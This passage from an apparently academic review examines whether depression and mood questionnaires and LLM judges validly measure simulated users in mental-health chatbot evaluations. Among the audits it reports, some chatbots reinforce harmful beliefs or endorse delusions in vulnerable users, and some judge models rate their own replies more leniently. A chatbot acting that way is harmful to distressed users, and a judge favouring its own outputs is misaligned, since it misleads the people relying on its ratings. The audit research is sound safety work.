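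The component seems to reflect both how readily a model claims an inner life and how willing it is to give unflattering answers. Models that scored high on it tended to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset. Three psychology students rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner experience tended to be associated with high scores, and items that make the respondent look good with low scores.

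However, the six properties the students rated together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. The item most strongly related to it was about rarely changing one's mind, which is hardly a vivid inner experience. The interpretation is plausible but incomplete. If it is even partly right, a high anxiety score may reflect how readily a model speaks as someone with feelings, and two models' scores can differ for that reason alone.

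The component persisted under the analog prompt, where it explained 41.3% of the variation, though the models' order changed considerably. Whether it persists under the human prompt is less clear. The models' answers became much more alike, especially on some items about inner life. For example, answers about whether they could easily picture a scene from their past varied more than 13 times as much under the neutral prompt as under the human prompt. Items with the largest drops in disagreement also tended to contribute less to the main factor of their questionnaire. The human prompt therefore removes much of the disagreement behind the component, but this doesn't prove the component disappears. As Plisiecki and colleagues note, asking every model to imitate a typical person could make their answers more alike on any item.

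Evaluators of simulated users give their models many personas to play, so scores can vary with the persona as well as the model. In the ADHD study, the persona mattered far more than the choice of model. But how readily a model claims feelings could still raise or lower the scores of every persona it plays.

### Testing a model and testing a persona

In most of this research, the model answers questions about itself. An evaluator who gives the PHQ-9 to a simulated user wants to know how often the character has slept badly, so it doesn't matter whether GPT-4o sleeps. The heart rate monitor is a poor comparison here because a monitor on an actor's wrist measures the actor's pulse even if the character is having a heart attack, whereas the actor can fill in a questionnaire as the character.

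The premise that the construct does not exist in a language model is therefore a much weaker objection to testing simulated users. A character can have well-defined symptoms even if the model has none, because the persona states them or readers can infer them. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) mentions that public votes on fictional characters can establish their traits without asking the model. Under the definition of validity that Sühr and colleagues adopt, personas have an advantage over patients, because an evaluator can make the same character more or less depressed and check whether the score changes to match, which nobody could do to a patient.

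This reply holds only for symptoms that the persona's description covers. A real trainee with a PHQ-9 score of 16 could report whether their appetite had changed in the last two weeks. If the persona doesn't mention appetite, there is no fact to report until the model makes one up, and it may make up a different one on the next run. The total then combines the character's stated symptoms with the model's general idea of depression. Something similar may explain the uniformly high shape and weight scores in the eating disorder study.

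A questionnaire's scores get their meaning from validation in a population, and simulated users lie outside that population. No one sampled simulated trainees when setting the PHQ-9's thresholds, and describing a trainee as "22 years old" in a prompt does not make it a member of the population that was sampled. An evaluator can still use the form as a checklist of the character's symptoms, but this requires evidence that the answers fit the character, which the clinical studies of the PHQ-9 do not provide.

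The premise about how the items work has to be tested again with personas. Sühr and colleagues report that it failed for personas on a personality test. Their result makes the same failure more likely for depression questionnaires but does not establish it, because clinical personas differ in severity by design and may produce a clearer pattern.

When models are given a persona, their answers may also fail to match their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models rated themselves as much more agreeable (a regression coefficient of 3.95). But when they answered moral dilemmas and were then shown a user's opposing opinion, they gave in about as often as without the persona (0.03). In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), prompts that described a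 disposition likewise changed self-reports much more than the risks the models took.

These models had only a trait to adopt, whereas a simulated user also has a life history and a conversation partner, and the behaviour that matters is what it writes. The ADHD personas wrote differently according to their assigned severity. But sounding like the character is an easy test to pass, and *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) criticises role-play benchmarks for mainly checking that. A simulated user could write in a convincingly hopeless tone, score 22 on the PHQ-9, and still take up every suggestion the chatbot makes, which few severely depressed people would do.

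The distinction between model and persona depends on the model staying in character when it receives the questionnaire. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied this in AI agents that run for long periods under a persona. In all 20 sessions with the persona description in the prompt, the agents kept speaking as the persona. Without the description, a single automated message was usually enough to make them speak as the underlying software, although a long earlier conversation with a person, rich in details of the persona, could prevent this. An evaluator who wants the trainee's answers should therefore keep the description in the prompt during the questionnaire, but this also makes it easy for the model to copy its answers from the description.

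## The case for scoring the conversation instead of the simulated user

A model that fills in a questionnaire for a simulated user works from two texts, the persona and the conversation. If the score at best summarises the conversation, it is a reader's rating of those texts, like a teacher's mark for an essay. The clinical studies supporting the PHQ-9 can't show whether that rating is a good one. Evaluators have to check it as they would any other rating, by testing whether raters agree with one another and with people better placed to judge. Some evaluators drop the questionnaire altogether and have a model rate the chatbot, because they want to know how the chatbot behaved.

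Questionnaire scores can fail to reflect what happens in a conversation. In the ADHD study, for example, they did not show that the characters had become milder. An evaluator who wants to summarize a conversation would do better to have its text rated directly.

### How a transcript becomes a PANAS score

Evaluators of counselling chatbots often use the PANAS, the list of ten positive and ten negative feelings, in a way that fits this view almost exactly. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) describes a system that writes counselling sessions. Developers can use these to train chatbots because records of real sessions are private. Several language models together produce the counsellor's replies, and another model plays the user. The simulated user receives an intake form and a positive, neutral or negative attitude to counselling. One form describes a 45-year-old office worker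 who enjoys running but has come to believe she can't run far.

To score a session, GPT-4o first reads the intake form alone and rates each of the 20 feelings from 1 to 5. It then reads the form together with the session and rates them again. The researchers average the ten positive and the ten negative feelings separately for each reading, then subtract the first averages from the second. A session counts as improving the user's mood if the positive average rises and the negative average falls. The model that played the user takes no part in the rating.

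Mandal and colleagues credit the use of the PANAS for this purpose to CACTUS, a collection of synthetic therapy sessions that Lee, Kim and colleagues published in 2024. The intake forms and the three attitudes also come from CACTUS.

One difficulty is that the two readings rest on different evidence. The runner's form covers her problem, its history, her job and her friends, but little about how alert, proud or jittery she feels. A session of up to 40 messages gives the judge much more evidence, and its ratings for "interested" and "attentive" could rise simply because she is taking part in a conversation. An evaluator could estimate this effect by having the judge rate the form together with a chat about something irrelevant. The problem matters less when evaluators compare counsellors, because all of them start from the same forms.

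The user's attitude raises a more serious doubt. Mandal and colleagues compared MAGneT with CACTUS and with Psych8k, a simpler method in which one model plays the counsellor from a short prompt. The table gives the average change in positive feelings, then in negative feelings.

| Attitude in the user's instructions | MAGneT | CACTUS | Psych8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.13 / −0.73 | +0.86 / −0.64 | +1.12 / −0.78 |
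| Neutral | +0.82 / −0.41 | +0.64 / −0.45 | +0.80 / −0.43 |
| Negative | −0.15 / −0.25 | −0.10 / −0.30 | −0.01 / −0.30 |

The attitude made far more difference than the counsellor. With MAGneT, positive feelings rose by 1.28 points more in users with a positive attitude than in those with a negative one. The largest gap between two counsellors for the same attitude was 0.27. The instructions for the positive attitude include "a hopeful outlook towards the therapeutic outcomes", and those for the negative attitude include sarcasm, self-criticism and hopelessness. The intake form contains none of this, so the first reading is the same for all three attitudes. The instruction affects only the second reading, so its effect is counted as change. A user told to be hopeful therefore looks like one the session has helped. Real people with a positive attitude may well benefit more from counselling,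 but this score can't separate that benefit from the effect of the instruction.

GPT-4o, the judge, scored MAGneT slightly lower than Psych8k with negative users. Mandal and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o may mark sessions down because MAGneT's counsellor challenges these users, who then voice more negative feelings. Clinical psychologists who compared sessions with negative users preferred MAGneT's to Psych8k's on all nine aspects of counselling, in 76.5% to 91.2% of comparisons depending on the aspect, and the researchers concluded that judge bias explained the low scores. But the psychologists rated qualities such as professionalism and supportiveness, not how the user felt. The psychologists and GPT-4o could both be right, because good counselling can leave someone feeling worse that afternoon.

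The choice of judge has a similar problem. Mandal and colleagues chose GPT-4o because earlier work had found that it agrees closely with experts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers the counsellor's skills. But a model may be good at judging whether a counsellor asked good questions, which is visible in a transcript, and still be poor at judging whether the user feels guilty, which often isn't.

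### Simulated users who rate themselves

Some evaluators use the model that plays the user to produce the ratings as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, used this method to test MusPsy, a counselling model they trained to work over several sessions. They took the histories of 100 simulated users from published case reports and gave each user up to six sessions. After every session, the model playing the user produced PANAS ratings and updated its description of the user's state, which it used to start the next session.

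Over the six sessions, the positive feelings of MusPsy's users increased and their negative feelings decreased. Users of the other counselling models stopped improving after about two sessions, because those models kept repeating much the same content.

Wang and colleagues describe these ratings as coming entirely from the user's perspective, but they prompt the model for the score that a client undergoing such a session "likely exhibits". The answer is therefore an estimate about a client, which is closer to the MAGneT judge's reading than to a self-report.

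The two procedures differ more in what happens after an error. An error by the MAGneT judge makes one score wrong, but if the MusPsy user's model wrongly records that the user has become calmer, the next session starts with a calmer user, who will probably talk that way too. A steady rise over six sessions could therefore come partly from one such error carried forward. The flat results for the other counsellors are evidence against the model writing a recovery whatever happens. Wang and colleagues concede that they paid too little attention to users who resist treatment, the group for which the MAGneT study's improvement in positive feelings disappeared.

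### How well models read what people feel

The obvious way to check a rating of someone's mood is to ask the person. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 50 volunteers who each had a real personal problem to talk about. The volunteers discussed it with five chatbots without knowing which was which. After each conversation of at least ten turns, they rated it from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including how much their mood had improved. Four language models then rated the 183 usable conversations.

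When the models had only the transcript, their ratings of mood improvement correlated with the volunteers' own at 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the model. When they also had the volunteer's profile, with details such as personality, problem and goals, the correlations rose to 0.46 to 0.54. In a third version, the models were given another model's turn-by-turn notes on what the volunteer was probably thinking and feeling, and the correlations reached 0.48 to 0.61. Across all ten points, they were mostly about 0.4 to 0.5.

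Ye and colleagues call this moderate but usable, given how subjective the ratings are. That seems fair for comparing chatbots over many conversations. The correlation is too weak to support statements about individuals, since even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in how much people's mood improved.

The gain from the profile is a point in favour of simulating users and against the view that only the transcript matters. Ye and colleagues give the example of two people who hear "Don't be too hard on yourself" after a failed presentation. One takes it as encouragement, while the other, a perfectionist, feels that it belittles their sense of responsibility. A model that simulates the particular listener predicts that listener's rating better than one that uses only the words.

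This evidence is limited because the profiles and messages in the comparison came from real people. In the EmoHarbor benchmark, a model also writes the user's side of the conversation, and the volunteers' ratings do not test that step. Ye and colleagues also selected psychologically stable volunteers, so the correlations may not hold for the vulnerable people whom safety evaluations are meant to protect.

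*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. Its simulated user keeps a running emotion score and writes down its thoughts after each reply, and the final score is the chatbot's mark. This mark correlated at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how far a helper shows understanding, respect and sincerity.

However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the inventory, not a person. It rated the 12 statements by reading the simulated user's thoughts, and it was also the default model for playing the user. Those thoughts explain why the emotion score went up or down. If a model reads its own explanation and reaches a similar verdict, that consistency is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

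Two other checks in the study are more informative. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different models playing the user and got similar rankings of ten chatbots, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so the ranking doesn't depend on quirks of DeepSeek. They also gave four people 100 excerpts, with the same background information the model had, and asked whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. The model agreed with them 85.3% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. So the model judges the direction of a feeling about as well as an ordinary reader. But unlike the EmoHarbor volunteers, who knew their own feelings, these readers were guessing at those of a fictional person.

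A model's ratings can also differ from human readers' ratings of the same text. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of simulating a therapy client. Annotators with a background in psychology rated the simulated clients on five qualities, such as realism and how authentic their resistance to the therapist felt, and GPT-5.4 rated them using the same guidelines. The annotators rated the new method, PatientAct, highest on all five qualities, but GPT-5.4 rated it highest on only two. Correlations between the model's ratings and the annotators' ranged from 0.09 to 0.37.

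The researchers then removed the steps in which PatientAct determines how the client feels and behaves before it writes a reply. The annotators rated this reduced version lower on all five qualities, while GPT-5.4 rated it higher on all five. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4's ratings would have kept the version that people found worse. The annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, which lowers the correlations but hardly explains why the two sets of ratings moved in opposite directions. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may rate text higher when it is close to the default style of its own model family, since the related GPT-4o wrote all the clients' messages.

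GPT-5.4 was rating clients in this study, so its errors may not carry over to ratings of chatbots or of mood. But the study does show that evaluators can't assume a judge that works for one question will work for another. The judge in EmoHarbor did tolerably well and the one in the PatientAct study did badly, though the transcripts were similar.

### Audits that score the chatbot

An evaluator looking for faults in a chatbot needs a simulated user only to bring them out. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) present an audit of this kind, SIM-VAIL, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief, help with a risky plan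 or a substitute for human company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile, with instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward an unsafe reply.

Nine chatbots each talked to every profile three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model then rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 criteria, including whether they reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dependence. The simulated users filled in no questionnaires, and none of the scores measured their mood.

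Weilnhammer and colleagues state that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". This matters less here than it would for a depression score. If a chatbot endorses a delusion, it has made a mistake even if few patients would phrase the message quite that way. The messages must still be plausible, or the audit will find faults that never occur in practice. Doctors who read the messages rated their realism 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial.

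Ratings of concern were highest for users with psychosis and mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose as conversations went on. Grok 4 was the worst-rated chatbot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best. Since Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average concern rating rose from 1.0 to 1.9. That was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.0, though the 3.0 came from the Claude judge, so the comparison mixes two raters. In another check, four models that served as both chatbot and judge rated their own replies more leniently than the other judges did.

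Because the audit scores the chatbot's behaviour, the researchers could also experiment on it. In about 500 conversations, they replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. This is evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse, and it requires no assumption about what the user felt.

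It is less clear how far clinicians share the judge's standards. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 single exchanges, some of them more than once. The correlation between a doctor and the judge was 0.49, and between two doctors 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues correctly infer that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician, but the doctors often disagreed about what was concerning, so agreeing with them as well as a colleague does is a weak test. None reported specialising in psychiatry, though 17 did not disclose a specialty. A psychiatrist agreed with the judge more closely on whole conversations, at 0.73, but had helped design the audit.

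Two judge models from different developers gave whole conversations scores that correlated at 0.91. This figure isn't directly comparable to the doctors' 0.41, which was for single exchanges. As in the study by Contreras, the models may agree partly because they share a standard that people do not.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) evaluates something much narrower, the chatbot's response to users who may be suicidal. Of its 100 personas, written with clinicians, 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. The paper recommends two conversations per persona, each of up to 30 turns. An LLM judge then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, and each answer determines the next question. The questions cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the user to human help, replies supportively and is open about the limits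 of AI. On each of these five points, the chatbot's conduct counts as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful, unless the point did not arise.

In a separate validation study, clinicians using this scheme agreed with one another at 0.77, after correction for chance, and the judge agreed with the clinicians at 0.77 or higher. These figures use a different statistic from the SIM-VAIL correlations and concern a different task, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.49 may overstate or understate the real difference. The clinicians had also practised with the scheme. But Belli and colleagues report that agreement improved when they broke the scheme into narrow questions, which makes sense because a rater can check the transcript to see whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts. A rater has to weigh several things at once to place a reply on a ten-point scale of concern, and may have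 to guess how jittery a user feels.

### What an evaluator gives up

Audits like these do not directly measure how users fare. Belli and colleagues say they test safety, not efficacy. A chatbot could follow best practice on all five of their points and still leave the user no better off. EmoAgent reports how often simulated users get worse, so it at least tries to address what worries most people about these chatbots.

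Inferring harm from a chatbot's behaviour requires assuming that the behaviours in the scheme help or hurt people. For suicide risk, prevention research supports that assumption, but most of it concerns help from humans. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that experts have yet to agree on best practice for chatbots. Their scheme rewards a chatbot for guiding users to human care, but if it does so in every message, a real user might call a helpline or might close the window. The simulated users in VERA-MH often left early in apparent frustration, but they had been instructed to stop once they expected nothing more of use, so their leaving is poor evidence of what people would do.

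Scoring the chatbot still leaves the result dependent on the simulated user, because the chatbot can only be tested on situations that come up in the conversation. According to Sabour and colleagues, most simulated clients disclose too readily and accept advice too easily. If such a user announces suicidal thoughts in the second message, the chatbot doesn't have to notice any hints, and it may get a better rating than it deserves.

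SIM-VAIL has the opposite problem, since its simulated users try to provoke failures and can end the conversation once they succeed. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't capture every way a conversation may go wrong. But users who try to provoke failures may also produce more of them than real users would, so the average may not be a lower bound. The audit can show that a chatbot is capable of a certain failure and that it is more prone to that failure than another chatbot under identical provocation.

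To connect such ratings with outcomes, researchers would have to rate conversations that real people had with a chatbot and then find out how those people were doing. The EmoHarbor volunteers provide a small part of this evidence, but only for stable people and only for their mood right after a chat.

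## Whether the questions work the same way in simulated users and in people

An evaluator who places a simulated user in the "moderately severe" band of the PHQ-9 relies on thresholds that come from patients. This makes sense only if a total score of 16 means the same severity in simulated users and patients. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare two groups of people, such as younger and older patients. Their standard approach is to check whether each question relates to the condition in the same way in both groups. If it does, the questionnaire has measurement invariance across those groups.

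### What has to be equal

The check uses the same relation between trait and answer as before, now written for each item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

For the PHQ-9's item on sleep, Xᵢ is a respondent's score, ξ is the severity of their depression, and εᵢ is noise, such as the effect of a loud neighbour. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score at the zero point of the severity scale, which researchers often set at the average of one group. The loading λᵢ is how many points the expected score rises for each unit of severity. Because answers come in four categories, many studies replace the intercept with the thresholds at which people switch from one answer to the next, but the logic is the same.

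Researchers test for equality in stages. Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same factors in both groups. It shows only that the questionnaire has the same general structure in both, so researchers can't yet compare numbers. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so a step in severity changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can then compare how much severity varies within each group, or how closely it correlates with something else, such as days off work. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need before they can compare the groups' average severity. Some researchers also require equal amounts of error, known as residual or strict invariance, before they compare raw totals.

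At each stage, researchers add a restriction and check how much worse the statistical model fits the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least 0.90. If a restriction lowers the CFI by more than 0.01, the questionnaire usually fails at that stage.

Differences in intercepts matter most when an evaluator uses clinical thresholds. If each of the nine PHQ-9 intercepts were 0.4 higher in personas than in patients, the personas' totals would be 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 points higher on average at equal severity. A patient who scored 8 would fall below the threshold of 10, but an equally depressed persona would score 11 or 12 and count as a case. This could happen even if the loadings were identical, so a test that stopped at metric invariance would not detect it. The shift does not affect how personas rank against one another, because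 it raises every total by the same amount. It also cancels out of a before-and-after difference, as long as the intercepts stay the same during the conversation.

Unequal loadings distort differences and changes in scores. If one step in severity adds 0.3 points to each of nine items in patients and 0.45 in personas, an improvement of two steps lowers a patient's total by 5.4 points and a persona's by 8.1, so the same recovery looks 50% larger in the simulation.

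Unequal error affects how many respondents cross a threshold. Suppose respondents with the same severity have normally distributed totals that average 8. About 2% of them will reach a threshold of 10 if the standard deviation is 1 point, and about 25% will if it is 3 points.

### The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 in patients

*Measurement invariance and differential item functioning of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7* (Delamain, Buckman and colleagues, 2024) compared adults under 65 with older adults, using data from 166,816 patients in eight English psychological therapy services. Both questionnaires showed measurement invariance, even though older people often sleep badly or tire easily for reasons unrelated to depression, which could have raised the intercepts of those items. The study also found little differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal severity from different groups tend to answer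 an item differently. Because only 7,491 of the patients were 65 or older and the two groups may have differed in more than age, the researchers repeated the analysis with a matched sample of 5,868. They got similar results.

Stochl and colleagues tested both forms across ten therapy sessions, with 22,362 patients at the first session and progressively fewer up to the tenth. Strict invariance held throughout, so therapists can compare a patient's totals from one session to the next. Each form's items reflected more than one factor, but the factors correlated so highly that a single total was still a reasonable measure of severity.

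Questionnaires don't always achieve such results, even in people. Earlier research cited by Stochl and colleagues found that four other depression scales were not invariant over time. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that personality questionnaires also have difficulty reaching full invariance across countries, although partial adjustments have allowed useful comparisons. So when a language model fails a test of invariance, some groups of people may fail it too. In either case, researchers can't compare averages until they have dealt with the items responsible.

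Rewording a questionnaire does not necessarily stop it from working. *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023) describes an eight-item depression questionnaire that a language model reworded to make repeated use less tedious. When people answered it, the factor loadings and intercepts hardly differed between the study's three conditions. A language model can evidently write depression items that work in people, but this does not establish whether the items work when a language model also answers them.

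### Tests on language models

Early results were poor. Contreras summarises a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave three language models the BFI-2, a questionnaire on the five main personality traits. The models' answers did not group by trait as people's answers do, and the five-factor structure fitted them far below the acceptable level. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, a response bias that can distort a factor structure by itself. Cronbach's alpha was still sometimes acceptable, so an evaluator who checked only alpha could have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

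Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran the formal tests in four preregistered studies. Each compared about 300 simulated respondents with about 300 people from the United Kingdom. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to impersonate someone of a given age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity, and to fill in the whole questionnaire at once. They used three differently worded prompts and averaged the answers to each item. The first two studies used existing questionnaires. For the other two, they used simulated answers to develop a new questionnaire and then gave it to people.

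| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change (existing) | No | No | No |
| Confidence in one's computer skills (existing) | Yes | Partly | No |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety about AI (new) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The amount of error differed between simulated and real respondents in all four studies. Cipriani and colleagues describe their results as consistent configural and metric invariance, but this overstates them. On the climate questionnaire, the four expected factors did not fit the simulated answers alone (CFI 0.83). On the computer skills questionnaire, requiring equal loadings in both groups lowered the CFI by 0.016, more than the 0.01 that the researchers had allowed.

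The results for the new questionnaires are more impressive, because no one had published data on them and GPT-4o-mini could not have memorised the right structure. The factors from the simulated answers still fitted real people's answers well. But the researchers had built these questionnaires from items that formed clear factors in the simulated data, and had probably dropped items that the model handled oddly, which no one has done for the PHQ-9.

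Simulated scores can differ from people's scores even when scalar invariance holds. Average shame and guilt differed significantly between the two groups, and the spread of scores differed on every subscale in all four studies. Where scalar invariance holds, a difference in averages can be read as a difference in shame rather than in how the items work.

A shared structure is also weak evidence that simulated users match individual people. In the study of computer skills, each simulated respondent had a real counterpart of the same age and gender, but simulated and real scores for the same skill correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34. Simulated scores for using technology safely correlated more strongly with the counterparts' scores for solving problems (0.29) than with their scores for safe use (0.20).

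Describing people in more detail than age and gender might give better results. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) created "digital twins" of real people by putting their survey answers and other personal details into the prompt. The twins answered a personality questionnaire, and Zhang and Ma applied a version of the invariance test that looks for clusters of related items instead of factors. With one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, the twins' answers formed the expected five clusters however much detail the prompt contained. With other models, the answers often matched this structure only partly.

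No comparison between twins and people reached metric invariance, even with the fullest descriptions. More than half of the items had different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins. The differences recurred most in openness and in neuroticism, the trait closest to anxiety and low mood. If the same were true of the PHQ-9's items, a recovery would look larger in simulated users than in patients, as described above.

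Sometimes the formal test gives no result. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work. They attempted an invariance check but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not reliably reach a solution. They then compared loadings directly, using a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match, and shuffled the items at random to see how high the coefficient would be by chance.

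For items about work performance, the average match was 0.83, compared with 0.37 when the items were shuffled to estimate chance. For items about engagement at work, the average match was 0.86, but shuffled items gave 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. In the language models' answers, an average of 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too alike to count as separate measures, compared with 33% in the employees' answers.

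In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, as personas with different demographics. Some items worked differently for male and female personas with equally severe depression, but the pattern did not match human data. For example, if women reported crying more readily than equally depressed men, a model might miss that difference and produce one on another item. The gap between male and female total scores would then be biased in a different way than it is in people. The study suggests that chance variation between samples may explain the differences better than the wording of the items.

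Cipriani and colleagues, by contrast, found full invariance between simulated men and women on their two new questionnaires. The studies used different questionnaires and models, so their results don't conflict. Invariance between two simulated groups doesn't show that a model reproduces the differences between real men and women.

### What counts as one respondent

All these tests treat each completed questionnaire as one respondent. With people that is rarely a problem, but a language model can complete the same questionnaire a thousand times. To see why this matters, consider how researchers estimate loadings. In the model above, if errors are independent of each other and of severity, the covariance between two items is

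Cov(Xᵢ, Xₖ) = λᵢλₖ Var(ξ)

where Var(ξ) is the variance of severity among the respondents. Researchers observe the covariances and work back to the loadings. If an evaluator repeats one prompt 300 times, the result is 300 forms from a character whose severity never changes. Var(ξ) is then zero, and the answers contain no information about the loadings. The items may still correlate, for instance because the model happens to start one form with a high answer and keeps the rest consistent with it. A factor analysis would then describe this accident and not depression.

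Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge the objection that treating random variation in one model's output as differences between individuals is a "category error". The objection applies at least partly to their own data. Their simulated respondents differed only in age, gender and ethnicity, which are weak predictors of how ashamed someone is of using AI, so much of the variation must have come from chance. The researchers also averaged three replies for each respondent, one from each of three prompts, which removes some of that chance variation.

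Varying the personas avoids this problem but gives the evaluator considerable control over the result. Suppose 300 personas differ only in whether the prompt describes their depression as mild, moderate or severe. All nine PHQ-9 items will probably rise and fall together, and the analysis will show one strong factor. If half of the personas also work night shifts and sleep badly as a result, the sleep item will follow the others less closely and its loading will fall, even though the model and the questionnaire are the same. In research on patients, the population determines the mix of symptoms, and researchers only decide how to sample it.

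Simulated users' answers also depend on how the evaluator presents the persona and the questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored how similar each model's answers were to the employees' on a scale from 0 to 1, combining averages, correlations and other properties. Adding the full profile to the prompt raised this score by 0.18 on average. Splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate requests, so that a model no longer had all its answers in context, shifted one model's subscale scores by as much as 1.26 in Cohen's d, where 0.8 counts as large.

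Researchers can also count each model as one respondent, as Plisiecki and colleagues did with 50 models. Of their 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value with a single component, which seems to reflect how readily a model claims an inner life. Because this result concerns differences between models, it provides little evidence about the structure one would find across 300 personas played by the same model.

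*Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* correctly treats repeated forms as repeated measurements of the same persona. An invariance test on simulated users should do the same, and it also needs many personas whose symptoms vary roughly as they do in patients. Cipriani and colleagues mention the common advice to recruit ten respondents per item, or at least about 300 in total. Steenstra and colleagues built 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, which is far too few. Kuhlmeier and colleagues defined 2,112 possible users, but all of them derive from five case descriptions, so their symptoms vary less than that number suggests.

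### Good results without a condition behind them

If a large and varied set of personas passed every stage of the test, an evaluator would have grounds to compare their totals with patients' totals. Passing still wouldn't show that the answers came from a condition the model was portraying. A model may simply reproduce the usual association between poor sleep, tiredness and low mood whenever a prompt mentions depression.

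Much of the pattern in people's answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing questionnaires without any respondents, cites a 2014 study of workplace surveys in which similarity in the questions' meaning explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations between people's answers. For one clinical questionnaire, analysing the text alone produced the same factors as analysing the responses. But wording can't replace respondents. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) notes that two questions may look related because they measure the same thing or just because they use similar words.

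Language models can pick up how questionnaire items relate to each other. *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4 rate how similar pairs of items were in meaning. A clustering program using only those ratings sorted the items of 43 questionnaires into their subscales with 66% accuracy, compared with 32% expected by chance. For eight scales, including the two halves of the PANAS, the ratings also tracked the correlations between scales found in people. The match between the two was a correlation of 0.73 using the median rating for each pair of scales, but only 0.41 using the mean.

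Models can also identify what a question measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an item measured a given trait, and they scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. A model that recognises a depression item can answer it consistently with the other depression items, even if the answers don't reflect a stable disposition.

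Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations between questionnaires closely matched the human ones (R² above 0.88), and did so much better than predictions based on similarity of wording. The models' answers evidently reflect how traits combine in people as well as how the questions are worded.

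They may apply this knowledge too regularly. Real symptoms don't always occur together, and some severely depressed patients sleep well. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and asked for each student's answers to six others, including the PANAS and a loneliness scale. Larger models reproduced the pattern of correlations better but exaggerated it. In the largest, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained to follow instructions, the correlations were roughly one and a half times as strong as in the students. Unreliable answers weaken correlations in people, but even after the researchers corrected for this, models with at least 7 billion parameters exaggerated the correlations by 19% to 39%. The strong loadings of Zhang and Ma's digital twins are also consistent with exaggeration.

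Hsu and colleagues also looked for the human pattern inside the models. For each of 16 traits, they compared a model's internal activity when a persona scored high with its activity when the persona scored low, then tested whether traits that go together in people produced similar differences in the model. In the largest instruction-trained model the correspondence was 0.66, which is some evidence of more than surface imitation. Without that training, the same model had a correspondence of only 0.13, yet it also exaggerated the correlations in its answers. Human-like answers can therefore occur without this kind of internal organisation. The researchers add that even where the internal pattern exists, they have not shown that it produces the answers.

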